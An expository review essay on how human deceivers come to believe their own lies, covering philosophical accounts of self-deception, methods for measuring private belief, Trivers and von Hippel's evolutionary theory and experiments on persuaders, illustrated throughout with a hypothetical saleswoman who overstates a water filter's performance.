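# How Deceivers Come to Believe Their Own Lies: Psychological Theories and Evidence

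## What it means to come to believe one's own lie

People who deceive others sometimes end up believing some or all of what they said. Philosophers have long argued over whether self-deception is possible. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s on how lying and persuading affect the speaker, and evolutionary biologists have asked how the false belief might benefit the person who holds it. These researchers do not always mean the same thing by belief or measure it the same way.

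A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A saleswoman has read a sound laboratory report that a water filter removes 60% of a contaminant, but she tells her customers that it removes 90%. A month later, a researcher privately asks her how much the filter really removes. He promises that nobody at the shop will see her answer and offers her more money the closer it is to the true figure. She answers that the filter removes 75%.

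A lie is a statement made to someone in order to be believed, by a speaker who thinks it is false. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). By this definition, the saleswoman lied when she said the filter removes 90%. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, so he has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. If the saleswoman had come to believe the 90% figure, her claim would still have been false, but it would no longer have been a lie. She now believes the figure is 75%, so she is still lying, but her claim exceeds her belief by 15 points instead of 30.

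A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, so a customer who laughs at the 90% figure has still been lied to. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. People can also deceive without lying. Someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to trap a thief, deceives the thief without saying anything.

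Private belief is what a person thinks is true when there is no audience to impress, and the researcher uses money and a closed door to try to reveal it. Self-deception means holding a false or unwarranted belief because of a motive to hold it, despite access to better evidence. It is not literally lying to oneself on the traditional definition, which requires another person to hear the lie. Self-deception is also narrower than believing one's own lie, because it requires a motive. If the saleswoman has said "90%" so often that she has lost track of which number came from the report, she has moved towards believing her lie without being motivated to believe it.

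### What can change in the liar

Four different outcomes are called believing one's own lie. The first is a changed attitude, meaning a change in how much the deceiver likes or approves of something. The saleswoman may think the filter a better buy than she did a month ago and still remember that the report gave 60%. The second is a changed memory, as when the researcher asks her what the report said and she answers 75%. The third is inflated confidence. Her estimate may stay the same, but she is surer of it than one laboratory report justifies, so she would bet too much on it. The fourth is repeating the false claim without believing it, as when she says 90% at the counter but 60% when she is rewarded for accuracy.

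If she trusts the researcher's promise, her answer of 75% is evidence that she is not merely repeating her lie, but it does not show which of the other outcomes occurred. She might remember the 60% and have decided that the laboratory was too harsh, misremember the report, or be averaging two numbers that she half recalls. The 75% also does not measure how sure she is, since she could give it with near certainty or with little confidence. The researcher would have to ask separately what the report said, how much she would bet and whether she would buy the filter herself. He would also need to ask a colleague of hers who read the same report but never sold a filter. If the colleague also says 75%, ordinary forgetting is enough to explain the figure, and the lie may have had no effect.

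### The two puzzles of self-deception

In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Mele (1997) traces the standard puzzles to the assumption that deceiving oneself works like deceiving somebody else. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim believes the falsehood. If the saleswoman is both deceiver and victim, she must believe that the filter removes 60% and also that it removes 90%. Mele calls this the static puzzle, because it concerns her state of mind at a single moment, and that state looks impossible. It is hardest to explain if she is aware of both beliefs at once, but she need not be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains, a person can believe a claim and also believe its denial without ever believing the two together.

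The dynamic puzzle concerns the process of self-deception. People ordinarily deceive on purpose and know they are doing it. If the saleswoman set out to make herself believe the 90% figure, she would know that it was false and that she was tricking herself, so it is hard to see how the trick could succeed. A minority of philosophers have concluded that the idea of self-deception is incoherent, but most have tried to solve the puzzle.

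One way to deceive oneself without holding contradictory beliefs at the same time is to forget the truth. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is untrue but counts on forgetting it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it, so he has deceived himself on purpose. Mele considers this case remote from everyday self-deception, in which a husband goes on believing that his wife is faithful despite the evidence in front of him. It is less remote for liars, because a lie can survive in a leaflet or in the liar's memory after the liar has forgotten that it was a lie. A saleswoman who printed a false figure of 90% in a brochure, forgot it was false, and looked it up a month later would be in Ike's position without having planned it.

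### A hidden true belief, or only a bias

Where no such gap in time exists, theorists have given two main answers. On the dual-representation view, the self-deceiver holds both the true and the false belief but is unaware of the true one. The psychologists Gur and Sackeim (1979) set out the standard criteria for this view in *Self-deception*. They considered it necessary and sufficient that a person holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and is unaware of it because of a motive.

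Gur and Sackeim then looked for this state in people listening to recorded voices. In the first experiment, 60 undergraduates identified voices as their own or someone else's. When people wrongly denied that a voice was theirs, bodily measures such as the skin's electrical response still showed the pattern that goes with recognising oneself. In the second experiment, 60 undergraduates experienced either a success or a failure before hearing the voices. Those who had failed made more errors about their own voices, while those who had succeeded made more errors about other people's. Gur and Sackeim concluded that motives drove the errors and that some of the misidentifications met all four criteria.

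The weak point of the argument for a hidden belief is its heavy reliance on the bodily response. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, got almost identical results with a target voice that was not the listener's own. According to Mele, the voices in their work belonged to acquaintances, so the skin may have been responding to familiarity. Mele adds that the threshold for a bodily reaction to one's own voice may be lower than the threshold for believing anything about it, even unconsciously.

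Mele makes a similar objection to a 1984 study by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky. Subjects held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. Before a second trial, the experimenters told some of them that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was. People tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele accepts that people shifted, that they had a motive to, and that most of the denials were sincere. But he argues that it is enough to suppose people took a longer or shorter dip as good news about their hearts, and that adding a hidden belief that they were doing it on purpose explains nothing more.

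Sackeim and Gur maintained their position in *Flavors of self-deception* (1997), a reply to Mele. They objected that if only self-reports count as evidence of belief, nobody could ever test for a belief outside awareness. They also asked how anyone can avoid threatening information without first recognising, at some level, that it is threatening. This is the best argument for the dual-representation view, and it does not depend on the voice experiments.

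Mele's alternative is the biased-processing view, on which self-deception needs only a motivated bias in gathering, judging or recalling evidence. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant data in a motivationally biased way.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal rather than a freakish way.
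4. The data that the person has at the time support the opposite belief better.

Nothing in the list requires a person to intend to deceive herself or to retain the true belief somewhere in her mind. Mele's example of Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, shows how someone might do neither. Beth lingers over photographs of happy times with him and avoids thinking about the days when he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She ends up believing, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else. She chooses what to dwell on because some memories are pleasant and others hurt, without trying to acquire that belief. Merely suspecting that an unwelcome thing is true can cause this kind of discomfort, even without a settled conviction.

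Critics think this leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their objection with Ellen, a student who insists that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and hurries away from her teacher. Some philosophers take her dread and avoidance as signs that she knows the truth. Mele answers that a suspicion would produce the same behaviour, and in 2012 he added to his conditions that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong. Other philosophers hold instead that someone like Ellen doesn't believe all is well, but sincerely avows it or pretends it to herself. The obvious objection is that she then hardly seems deceived. Chan and Rowbottom have proposed that confidence rises and falls with what the person is attending to and feeling. On their account, the saleswoman could be fairly sure of a high figure while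 talking to a customer and much less sure with the report open on her desk.

Mele's argument shows only that the experiments have not demonstrated a hidden true belief; such a belief may still exist. His view is the simpler of the two, but it has more difficulty explaining liars. His typical self-deceivers never come to believe the truth because biased thinking prevents it, whereas a liar must believe the truth at first, or she would not be lying. The saleswoman knew on the first day that the report gave 60%, so the biased-processing view has to explain how she revised or lost that belief.

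### Telling belief from pretence

Testing any of these theories requires a way to find out what people believe when they aren't performing. The most direct way is to pay them for accurate answers, as Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) did in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In American surveys, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Clinton, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Reagan. These answers might reflect real differences in belief, or respondents might be cheering for their party. Paying for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, averaged across the questions on which unpaid respondents had shown a gap, so much of the apparent difference in belief was partisan cheering.

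Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that under their method, someone who does not know the answer loses nothing by guessing in favour of his own side. So in their second experiment they also paid some people for admitting that they did not know. Among those people, the gap was about 80% smaller than among unpaid respondents. Similarly, the saleswoman's 75% may be a conviction or the flattering guess of someone who has forgotten the report. A modest payment for "I don't know" would help to distinguish the two.

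Paying people for accuracy can also change the belief that the payment is supposed to reveal. Mele and others argue that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when they have more to lose by being wrong, and that this explains why desire biases them on some occasions and not on others. Payment for accuracy gives them more to lose. The saleswoman may have believed in 80% or 85% until the researcher's offer made her think again. If so, her answer understates what she believed at the counter.

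When a respondent answers privately, her customer and employer don't see the answer, but the researcher is still there, and the respondent may doubt that her answer will stay secret. Even when she is alone, she has a reason to prefer a figure that excuses her if she would be ashamed of having cheated people.

Implicit measures are designed to avoid relying on what people are willing or able to report. Some record bodily responses, as in the voice experiments. Others, such as the Implicit Association Test, time how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, on the assumption that people sort faster when they associate the paired ideas. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, rely on splits between conscious and unconscious attitudes and memories to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. However, people can associate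 two ideas without believing a claim that connects them. After a month of saying "filter" and "90%" together, the saleswoman would link the two quickly whether or not she believed the claim.

In two further tests, the researcher interferes with the bias and observes the effect. One uses self-affirmation, which bolsters a person's sense of worth from a source unrelated to the question being asked. In the studies that Sherman and Cohen (2002) review, on political debate, health risks and sports teams' wins and losses, people who had affirmed themselves were more open to threatening information. The researcher might ask the saleswoman to write about her family or her faith and then repeat the question. If her estimate dropped towards 60%, her need to think well of herself had probably been inflating it. The drop would not show that she had known the truth all along, because she may simply have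 reassessed the evidence once she felt less defensive. If her estimate didn't change, the motive might still be her commission, since self-affirmation would not replace the money.

Researchers typically impose mental load by having people hold a string of digits in memory while they answer. A bias that takes effort to maintain should weaken under load. But keeping up a conscious lie takes effort too, and von Hippel and Trivers count relief from that effort among the advantages of self-deception. An estimate that falls under load could therefore come from a conscious liar struggling to keep up the lie, while one that holds steady could reflect an automatic bias or an honest mistake.

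### Explanations of purpose and of mechanism

Suppose the saleswoman's 75% survives all these checks and is what she really thinks. Two things still need explaining. The first is purpose, or why people are prone to such shifts at all and what they gain from them. Robert Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others is an explanation of purpose. The second is mechanism, or how her belief moved from 60% to 75%. The two kinds of explanation do not compete, because Trivers could be right about the benefit whichever process changed her belief, and a process could be real without benefiting her.

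The following sections set out competing explanations of how her private figure reached 75%. She may have searched for and weighed evidence in a way that favoured the filter because she wanted it to be good. She may have changed her attitude to fit what she had said, as the theory of cognitive dissonance holds. She may have shaped her message to hopeful customers and then remembered the message as the facts, or confused her own sales talk with the report. These accounts lead to different predictions about a saleswoman who has no stake in the filter and reads the 90% aloud from a script. Her private figure should stay near 60% if the change depends on wanting the filter to be good, but it could rise just as far if the change comes from mixing up sources.

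## The evolutionary argument that self-deception helps people deceive others

Robert Trivers first proposed a purpose for self-deception in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's popular book on natural selection. He reasoned that if deceit is a basic part of animal communication, as Dawkins argues, selection must favour animals that can spot it. This should in turn favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception.

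The idea was surprising because one would expect selection to favour accurate beliefs. A gazelle that misjudges its distance from a lion may get eaten. But some beliefs also affect how others behave. If a man overrates his strength and his rivals believe him, the error can spare him a fight he would have lost. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, wrote that Trivers's sentence might have the "highest ratio of profundity to words" in the history of the social sciences, although he also thinks that psychologists apply the idea too freely.

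Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the remark into a full theory in 2011. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed their article together with short commentaries by other researchers and a response. One of the commentaries, by McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, pointed out that experimenters had paid the hypothesis surprisingly little attention, which left it almost entirely speculative. The case for it therefore rested mainly on an argument with five premises:

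1. Deceiving others pays, and getting caught is costly.
2. People detect lies well enough for selection to favour better liars.
3. People who know they are lying show signs of nervousness, suppression and mental load.
4. Believing the lie removes those signs.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of acting on a false belief.

### What liars gain and risk

Someone who misleads others about his strength, wealth or loyalty can win mates, allies and goods that he would not otherwise get. But if they find him out, they stop trusting him and may retaliate. People will even pay to punish a cheat. In experiments Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, participants gave up their own money to fine group members who had contributed too little to a common pool, even though they would not be grouped with those members again.

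Most lies are minor. In a 1996 study by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, people kept diaries of their lies for a week. Students recorded about two lies a day and other adults about one, but they did not consider the lies serious, planned them little and rarely worried about getting caught. If all lies were like these, self-deception that made people better liars would have given them little evolutionary advantage. A defender of the theory can answer that rare lies matter more than common ones, because a lie about adultery or theft could change the course of a life, especially in a small group whose members all knew one another. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the theory applies mainly to serious lies and that everyday lies are weak evidence for or against it.

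### How well people detect lies

Hiding lies better helps liars only if listeners sometimes notice lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from over 200 reports in their 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*. People judging whether a speaker was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

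Von Hippel and Trivers argue that such experiments understate how well people detect lies. A student who lies because an experimenter told her to has almost nothing to lose, so she has little reason to be nervous. Her judges are usually strangers who cannot question her. Von Hippel and Trivers cite police officers who judged recordings of real interrogations and were right 72% of the time. They also cite diaries in which people reported that others had detected 15 to 23% of their lies.

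The diary figure supports them less than it may seem to. It is the share of lies that were discovered, so it should be compared with the 47% of lies that laboratory judges recognised, not the 54% of all their judgements that were right. Even at its highest, the diary figure is less than half of that 47%. The gap does not mean that people are less able to spot lies in ordinary conversation, since they are not on the lookout for them as laboratory judges are, but it is no evidence of a hidden talent for detecting lies either. The diarists were also guessing at what others had noticed, and people tend to overestimate how visible their feelings are.

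The police figure is better evidence. Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull had found something similar in 2004, when 99 British officers judged clips of real suspects and were right about 65% of the time. It is unclear whether the officers were unusually skilled or the suspects were unusually easy to read. The difference hardly matters for the theory, because either would mean that some listeners can catch some liars when the stakes are high.

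Some commentators replied that people really are poor at detecting lies. Raising the stakes helps less than one might expect, because it makes honest people nervous too. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, whether or not they were lying. Listeners also seldom catch liars by watching them. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. Self-deception can improve a liar's manner, but it does not protect the liar from physical evidence.

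Even if selection has improved liars as fast as it has improved lie-catchers, self-deception is a weak explanation for poor detection in most of these experiments, because the liars knew that they were lying. If judges can barely distinguish knowing liars from honest speakers, self-deception can do little to make lies harder to detect. And if the theory's supporters count good detection as evidence of selection and poor detection as evidence of successful self-deception, no detection rate could count against the theory.

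### What gives a knowing liar away

Von Hippel and Trivers describe several ways liars can give themselves away. A liar who thinks about the consequences of getting caught becomes nervous. If she tries to suppress her nervousness, the effort may show, for instance in a stiff face or a higher voice. Lying also takes mental effort, because she has to invent a story, keep it consistent and remember the truth to avoid revealing it, so she may pause for longer or give fewer details.

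*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, examined 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat tenser than people telling the truth, and their stories were less detailed and less plausible. Many familiar signs, such as looking away, had little or no connection with lying. The signs were clearer when liars had a strong motive to succeed, especially if their self-image was at stake, and when they were lying about something they had done wrong. This is the pattern to expect if nervousness gives liars away.

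Even these modest signs may be partly an illusion. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke simulated what happens when researchers run small studies and journals prefer positive results. He concluded that many published effects could be greatly inflated and that the literature did not show which individual signs were real. However, in a 2014 meta-analysis, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond could separate lies from truths with nearly 70% accuracy by statistically combining several signs. Liars may well behave differently, but in ways too faint or scattered for most listeners to use.

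The theory can be true even if liars show only faint signs of lying, because selection can act on an advantage of one percentage point over many generations. But a liar gains little by removing faint signs, so self-deception will benefit her overall only if the false belief does her very little harm.

### Whether believing the lie helps

If the saleswoman has convinced herself that the filter removes 90% of the contaminant, she has no secret to worry about, nothing to suppress and only one figure to remember. But she may still be nervous and look guilty, as even an honest saleswoman can when a customer is suspicious.

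The saleswoman knowingly lied to her first customers, so believing the lie could help her only with later ones. A colleague who wanted to sell filters and never opened the report would benefit from the start, although she would not be lying by the usual definition. Von Hippel and Trivers count avoiding the report as self-deception. They reason that since a seller can deceive a customer by withholding a fact, she can deceive herself by avoiding it. They therefore do not accept that the dual-representation view explains every case.

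In his commentary *Get Thee to a Laboratory*, David Dunning suggested that people might deceive better by not caring about the truth than by deceiving themselves. A saleswoman who has stopped caring whether 90% is right may be as relaxed as one who believes it, and she still knows the correct figure when she needs it. McKay and colleagues ask why psychopathy is not universal if glib performance is so valuable. A person who feels no guilt and little fear can lie comfortably without believing the lie. One possible answer is that other people learn to avoid those who feel no guilt, so being calm does the liar more harm than good. If so, an evolutionary account has to consider a liar's reputation and relationships as well as her performance, and von Hippel and Trivers say much more about performance.

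In *Self-Deception: Adaptation or By-product?*, Hugo Mercier objected that self-deception can make speakers less convincing by systematically biasing their beliefs. Listeners attend to a speaker's manner, but they also check claims against what they already know. Suppose a customer has read that filters of this type never remove more than 70%. A saleswoman who remembers the report can retreat to a safer claim or change the subject. If she has come to believe the 90% figure, she may insist on it and lose the sale. Mercier thinks these biases are by-products of other tendencies, including thinking well of oneself and looking for reasons that support one's existing view. On his account, people would show the biases even if they never helped anyone to deceive.

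Researchers need an experiment, rather than an argument of this kind, to settle whether believers persuade better than knowing liars. The experiment must change what persuaders believe and measure how well they persuade, and such experiments came only after the article.

### Less effort and less punishment

Von Hippel and Trivers add two benefits beyond hiding the signs of a lie. One is that a self-deceiver saves the mental effort of lying. Even if no customer would have noticed the strain, the saleswoman can use that effort to listen, answer questions and judge when to close the sale. How much she saves depends on how hard the lie was to keep up. "It removes 90%" is a simple claim, and after fifty customers she could probably repeat it with little effort, so believing it would save her little.

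People may also punish a self-deceiver less if the deception comes to light. They generally blame someone less for an honest mistake than for a deliberate lie, and the law of fraud makes a similar distinction. If a customer discovers the true figure, the saleswoman can say that she believed what she told him.

A knowing liar can say the same. Sincerity earns the saleswoman a lighter punishment only if people can distinguish a sincere excuse from a false one, so poor lie detection weakens this benefit too. Some benefit remains because accusers can look for other evidence. A manager might find a message in which she jokes about the real figure, or learn that she bought the filter for her own mother.

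### The price of a false belief

A few invented numbers show how the gains and costs fit together. Suppose the saleswoman earns $40 when a customer believes her and loses $160 in refunds and goodwill when a customer catches her. If she knows she is lying, one customer in five catches her. If she believes the claim, the proportion falls to 15%. Her average return per customer is then:

- as a knowing liar, 0.80 × $40 − 0.20 × $160 = $0;
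- as a self-deceiver, 0.85 × $40 − 0.15 × $160 = $10.

Believing the lie is therefore worth $10 per customer, before counting what the belief costs her elsewhere. More generally, let *p* be the chance that a customer catches a knowing liar, *q* the chance that he catches a self-deceiver, *G* the gain from a successful lie and *L* the loss from a failed one. Over *n* customers, self-deception pays when

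*n* (*p* − *q*)(*G* + *L*) > *C*,

where *C* is the total cost of acting on the false belief. Suppose that she installs the filter at home, finds it too weak for her own water and has to spend $300 on a replacement. With 50 customers she gains $500 from believing the lie, which more than covers the $300. With 20 customers she gains only $200, so she would have done better to keep lying knowingly. The result is also sensitive to how much her manner gives away. If believing the claim lowers her chance of getting caught by only one percentage point, 50 customers bring her just $100.

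If being caught costs a self-deceiver $100 instead of $160 because customers punish her more lightly, she gains a further 0.15 × $60 = $9 per customer. Even if her belief did not change her manner, and customers caught her 20% of the time whether or not she believed her pitch, the lighter punishment would be worth 0.20 × $60 = $12 per customer. A supporter of the theory who accepts that people are poor at reading faces could still point to this benefit, provided that accusers have some other way of recognising sincerity.

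For natural selection, these quantities would have to be measured in surviving offspring rather than dollars, and nobody has measured them for the people among whom self-deception is supposed to have evolved. The inequality gives a condition that must hold for the theory to work, but no reason to think that *C* was usually small.

Trivers knew that *C* could be very large. In 1982 he and Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, wrote about Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed into the Potomac River that January after taking off with ice on its wings, killing 78 people. During the take-off run, the co-pilot said that the instrument readings looked wrong, and the captain dismissed his doubts. Trivers and Newton interpreted the captain's confidence as self-deception. Such confidence may persuade a colleague or a passenger, but it does not make a plane with ice on its wings safer to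 fly.

A self-deceiver could limit the harm by keeping the truth available for some purposes. On the dual-representation view, the saleswoman might believe the 90% figure at the counter while an unconscious memory of 60% steers her away from buying the filter for her own home. Pinker writes approvingly of this division of labour, in which one part of the mind presents an inflated picture to other people while another keeps the whole person in touch with reality. On the biased-processing view, she has no such protection, because she may have lost the true figure altogether. But the protection is also risky, because customers may ask what filter she uses at home, and her choice could expose the deception even if her face shows no sign of it.

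### Overconfidence and the need for an audience

Von Hippel and Trivers extend their theory from particular lies to people's general opinion of themselves. People who overrate their abilities or looks show more confidence than is warranted, and others may reward them with jobs, votes or affection. A job candidate who has always believed she is the best in the field can persuade interviewers of it without lying.

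In one example of such self-enhancement, Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch (2008) altered photographs of people's faces to make them more or less attractive. When asked to find their own photograph, people tended to choose a version that had been made more attractive. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that the brain also stores a more accurate picture of the face and suppresses it. If it does not, he argues, the finding shows a bias and the term "self-deception" adds nothing. A thermostat that reads too low is inaccurate, but it isn't deceiving itself. Participants showed the same bias towards a friend's face, but not towards a near-stranger's, which makes the bias harder to explain as self-promotion.

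Cultural differences also complicate the extension. In his commentary, Steven Heine argued that East Asians overrate themselves much less than Westerners do, and that a high opinion of oneself is useful where people value confidence but harmful where they put harmony first. An evolved tendency could still vary this way if people learned when to express it, but it would then be a tendency to match one's self-opinion to what an audience rewards, not simply to think too well of oneself.

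Pinker accepts that self-deception can be useful when there is someone to deceive. His quarrel is with the claim, common among psychologists, that over-optimism is useful because it motivates people to try things. He asks readers to consider someone deciding whether to take on a risky venture that has a 35% chance of success and is a good bet. Evolution could have got her to accept it in either of two ways:

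- She acts only when she thinks the chance of success is above 50%, so her mind deludes her into thinking that it is 70%.
- She acts whenever she thinks the chance is above 30%, and she correctly believes that it is 35%.

Both people take the bet, and selection can act only on what they do. The bet therefore gives the first design no advantage, and selection should tend to work against that design because other decisions may draw on the same belief.

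Suppose the venture pays $700 if it succeeds and loses $300 if it fails, so it breaks even at a 30% chance of success. At the true chance of 35%, the deluded person and the accurate one both earn an average of 0.35 × $700 − 0.65 × $300 = $50. Now a partner offers each of them a side bet that pays $300 if the venture succeeds and costs $500 if it fails. The deluded person, who believes the chance of success is 70%, expects to gain 0.70 × $300 − 0.30 × $500 = $60 on average, so she accepts. At the true odds, she loses $220 on average. The accurate person calculates this loss and refuses.

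Pinker gives the example of a man who dresses too warmly every day, so he resets his thermometer to read five degrees too high. His clothes now suit the weather. But he also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in his potted plants, and when the temperature falls to 30°F one night, it reads 35°F, so he leaves them outside and they die. He should have kept the thermometer accurate and changed his rule about when to put on a sweater. If only one decision depended on the temperature, he could safely adjust either the thermometer or the rule, but Pinker notes that he would then need only a simple reflex, not a separate temperature reading.

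Pinker's argument leaves open the possibility of motivating delusions, but their defenders must explain why selection would have changed the belief when it could have changed the decision rule. They could answer that evolution does not always find the best design, and that a biased belief may have been easier to produce than a better rule. Pinker objects that this reply could explain anything, because whatever psychologists discover about people could then count as the best that evolution managed.

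An audience matters because other people react to what someone seems to believe. If the person with the venture needs investors and tells them that the chance of success is 70%, believing that figure might make her sound convinced, but privately lowering her threshold to 30% would not. Similarly, the saleswoman could motivate herself to sell filters just by deciding that a 60% filter was worth selling, so a false belief can help her only if her customers respond to it.

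### Self-deception for the sake of conscience

McKay and colleagues suggest that people may deceive themselves mainly because they want to see themselves as moral, since someone who believes her own claims does not have to face her own treachery. On this view, any success in deceiving others is a side effect. They quote a remark about the Victorian prime minister Gladstone, who was said to keep a card up his sleeve like every other politician but to think that the Lord had put it there.

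McKay and colleagues explain how this works through self-signalling, an idea that builds on the biology of signals between animals. A sender tries to look healthier or stronger than it is, and a receiver discounts the signal because it expects exaggeration. Senders may keep exaggerating even though no receiver is fooled, because one that stopped would look worse than the rest. McKay and colleagues propose that something similar happens within a person. One part of the mind produces statements and actions, and another interprets them. The two cannot share information directly, so the interpreting part has to learn what the person is like from what she says and does. People in the cold-water study were learning about themselves in this way when they interpreted a longer or shorter dip as good news about their hearts.

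When the saleswoman says that the filter is excellent and that she would never cheat a customer, she is therefore also sending a message to herself. If she believes it, she ends up like Gladstone and can deceive others without guilt. If she discounts it because she knows she has a motive to say it, it does her little good, but she may still be unable to stop. She would have no flattering motive for admitting that she cheats people, so she would believe the admission at once and think much less of herself. The result can be a ritual in which she repeatedly defends the filter without being convinced.

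Self-signalling explains why some people seem to insist on a flattering claim that they do not really believe, which von Hippel and Trivers have more difficulty explaining. If the purpose of self-deception is to help people lie more smoothly, a half-believed and over-emphatic claim is a failure, since it makes listeners suspicious. Self-signalling predicts such claims. However, the theory needs two parts of the mind that communicate only through outward behaviour. McKay and colleagues call this feature crucial, and it is a strong assumption about a single brain. Von Hippel and Trivers also divide the mind, but they do not treat the divisions as separate agents with interests of their own.

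### What the theory predicts for the saleswoman

If von Hippel and Trivers are right, the saleswoman's private figure should depend on the customers she expects to face. It should rise further if she sells in person to people who will question her and make trouble if they catch her than if she writes anonymous leaflets. Self-signalling predicts a smaller difference, because the leaflet writer also has a conscience to protect. A leaflet writer who privately said 75% would not refute von Hippel and Trivers, since an evolved habit can operate where it serves no purpose. But her figure should still have risen less than the in-person seller's.

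If the argument is right, her belief should also change early enough to help her persuade others. If she learns about the commission before she reads the report, she should interpret it more favorably than a colleague who learns about the commission afterwards. The script-reader with no stake in the filter should show no change in belief.

The theory also predicts more self-deception about matters of opinion than about figures that are easy to test. A customer with a cheap test kit can check whether the filter removes 90% of a contaminant, however sincere the saleswoman is. She has more to gain from sincerely believing that the filter is good value or that the laboratory was too strict, because customers who cannot check such claims have to judge them partly by her manner.

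Finally, customers who hear the same words should find her more convincing when she privately thinks the figure is 75% than when she thinks it is 60%. If they do not, she may still have come to believe part of her lie, but the evolutionary theory does not explain why.

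## Experiments on whether persuaders deceive themselves and gain by it

In their 2011 article, von Hippel and Trivers admitted that nobody had yet tested whether people deceive themselves more when they intend to deceive others. Researchers have since tested whether a motive to persuade changes what people privately believe, and whether the changed belief makes them more persuasive. The theory holds only if both are true. For example, if customers find believers more convincing but a commission has no effect on what sellers believe, the advantage goes only to sellers who were already mistaken.

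### Confidence before a paid interview

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) used a mock job market in Munich to test whether persuaders deceive themselves and whether they gain by it. The 288 participants took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they would later meet "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing an employer that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would play the employers, did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a €3 prize to encourage honest answers.

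Suppose a participant thinks she has a 55% chance of being in the top two. After she states a figure, the computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is higher than her figure, she has that percentage chance of winning the €3 prize. If it is lower, she wins the €3 only if she was in the top two. So if she says 65% and the computer draws 60%, she has a 55% chance of winning by her own estimate, when an honest answer would have given her 60%.

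In the results published in 2019, people who expected interviews put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others. Only half of them could be in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, but those with a reason to persuade were more so. The 4.2-point gap is weak evidence on its own. Chance would produce one that large about one time in twenty, and excluding one very pessimistic person in the control group makes the result statistically insignificant. But a follow-up with 400 people found a gap of 6.4 points (60.8% against 54.4%), which is much harder to attribute to chance.

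The prize does little to discourage small exaggerations. If a participant overstates her true belief by *d*, her chance of winning falls by *d*²/2. Exaggerating by 4.2 percentage points therefore lowers it by 0.042²/2, or about 0.09 percentage points, which costs her a quarter of a cent. A participant who was already rehearsing her pitch could accept that loss, but she would still need a reason to exaggerate to a computer. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested several possible reasons. They found no evidence that people exaggerated to seem consistent to the experimenter, to feel less guilty about lying later, or to enjoy the thought of winning. The shift was larger among people who expected confidence to help in the interviews, as the theory predicts.

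The timing also supports the theory. These people had not yet said anything to an employer, so they cannot have become more confident in order to justify a claim they had made.

### Choosing what to learn

The Munich participants became more confident without learning anything new about their scores, but other experiments let people decide what to find out. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to write persuasively about a fictional man, Mark. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 online participants first watched short videos of Mark and could stop after any of them. Some had to present him as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest had to convey whatever impression they formed. Some viewers first saw Mark return a wallet and recycle, then punch a friend and catcall. Others saw his behaviour improve.

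People asked to make Mark seem likable stopped watching sooner if they saw the good videos first. They then thought better of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The opposite happened among people asked to make him seem unlikable. Smith and her colleagues therefore reported both parts of the theory in one experiment. But a writer who stopped early had never seen Mark punch anyone, so she is more like the colleague who never opened the laboratory report than the saleswoman who read it and then lied about it.

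Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave people a similar choice about their own performance. They recruited 600 Americans online for a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their score for a reward. The others made the estimate first, then wrote the essay. Neither group knew about the second task while doing the first. Before the first of these tasks, about a third could pick ten test questions and see whether they had answered them correctly.

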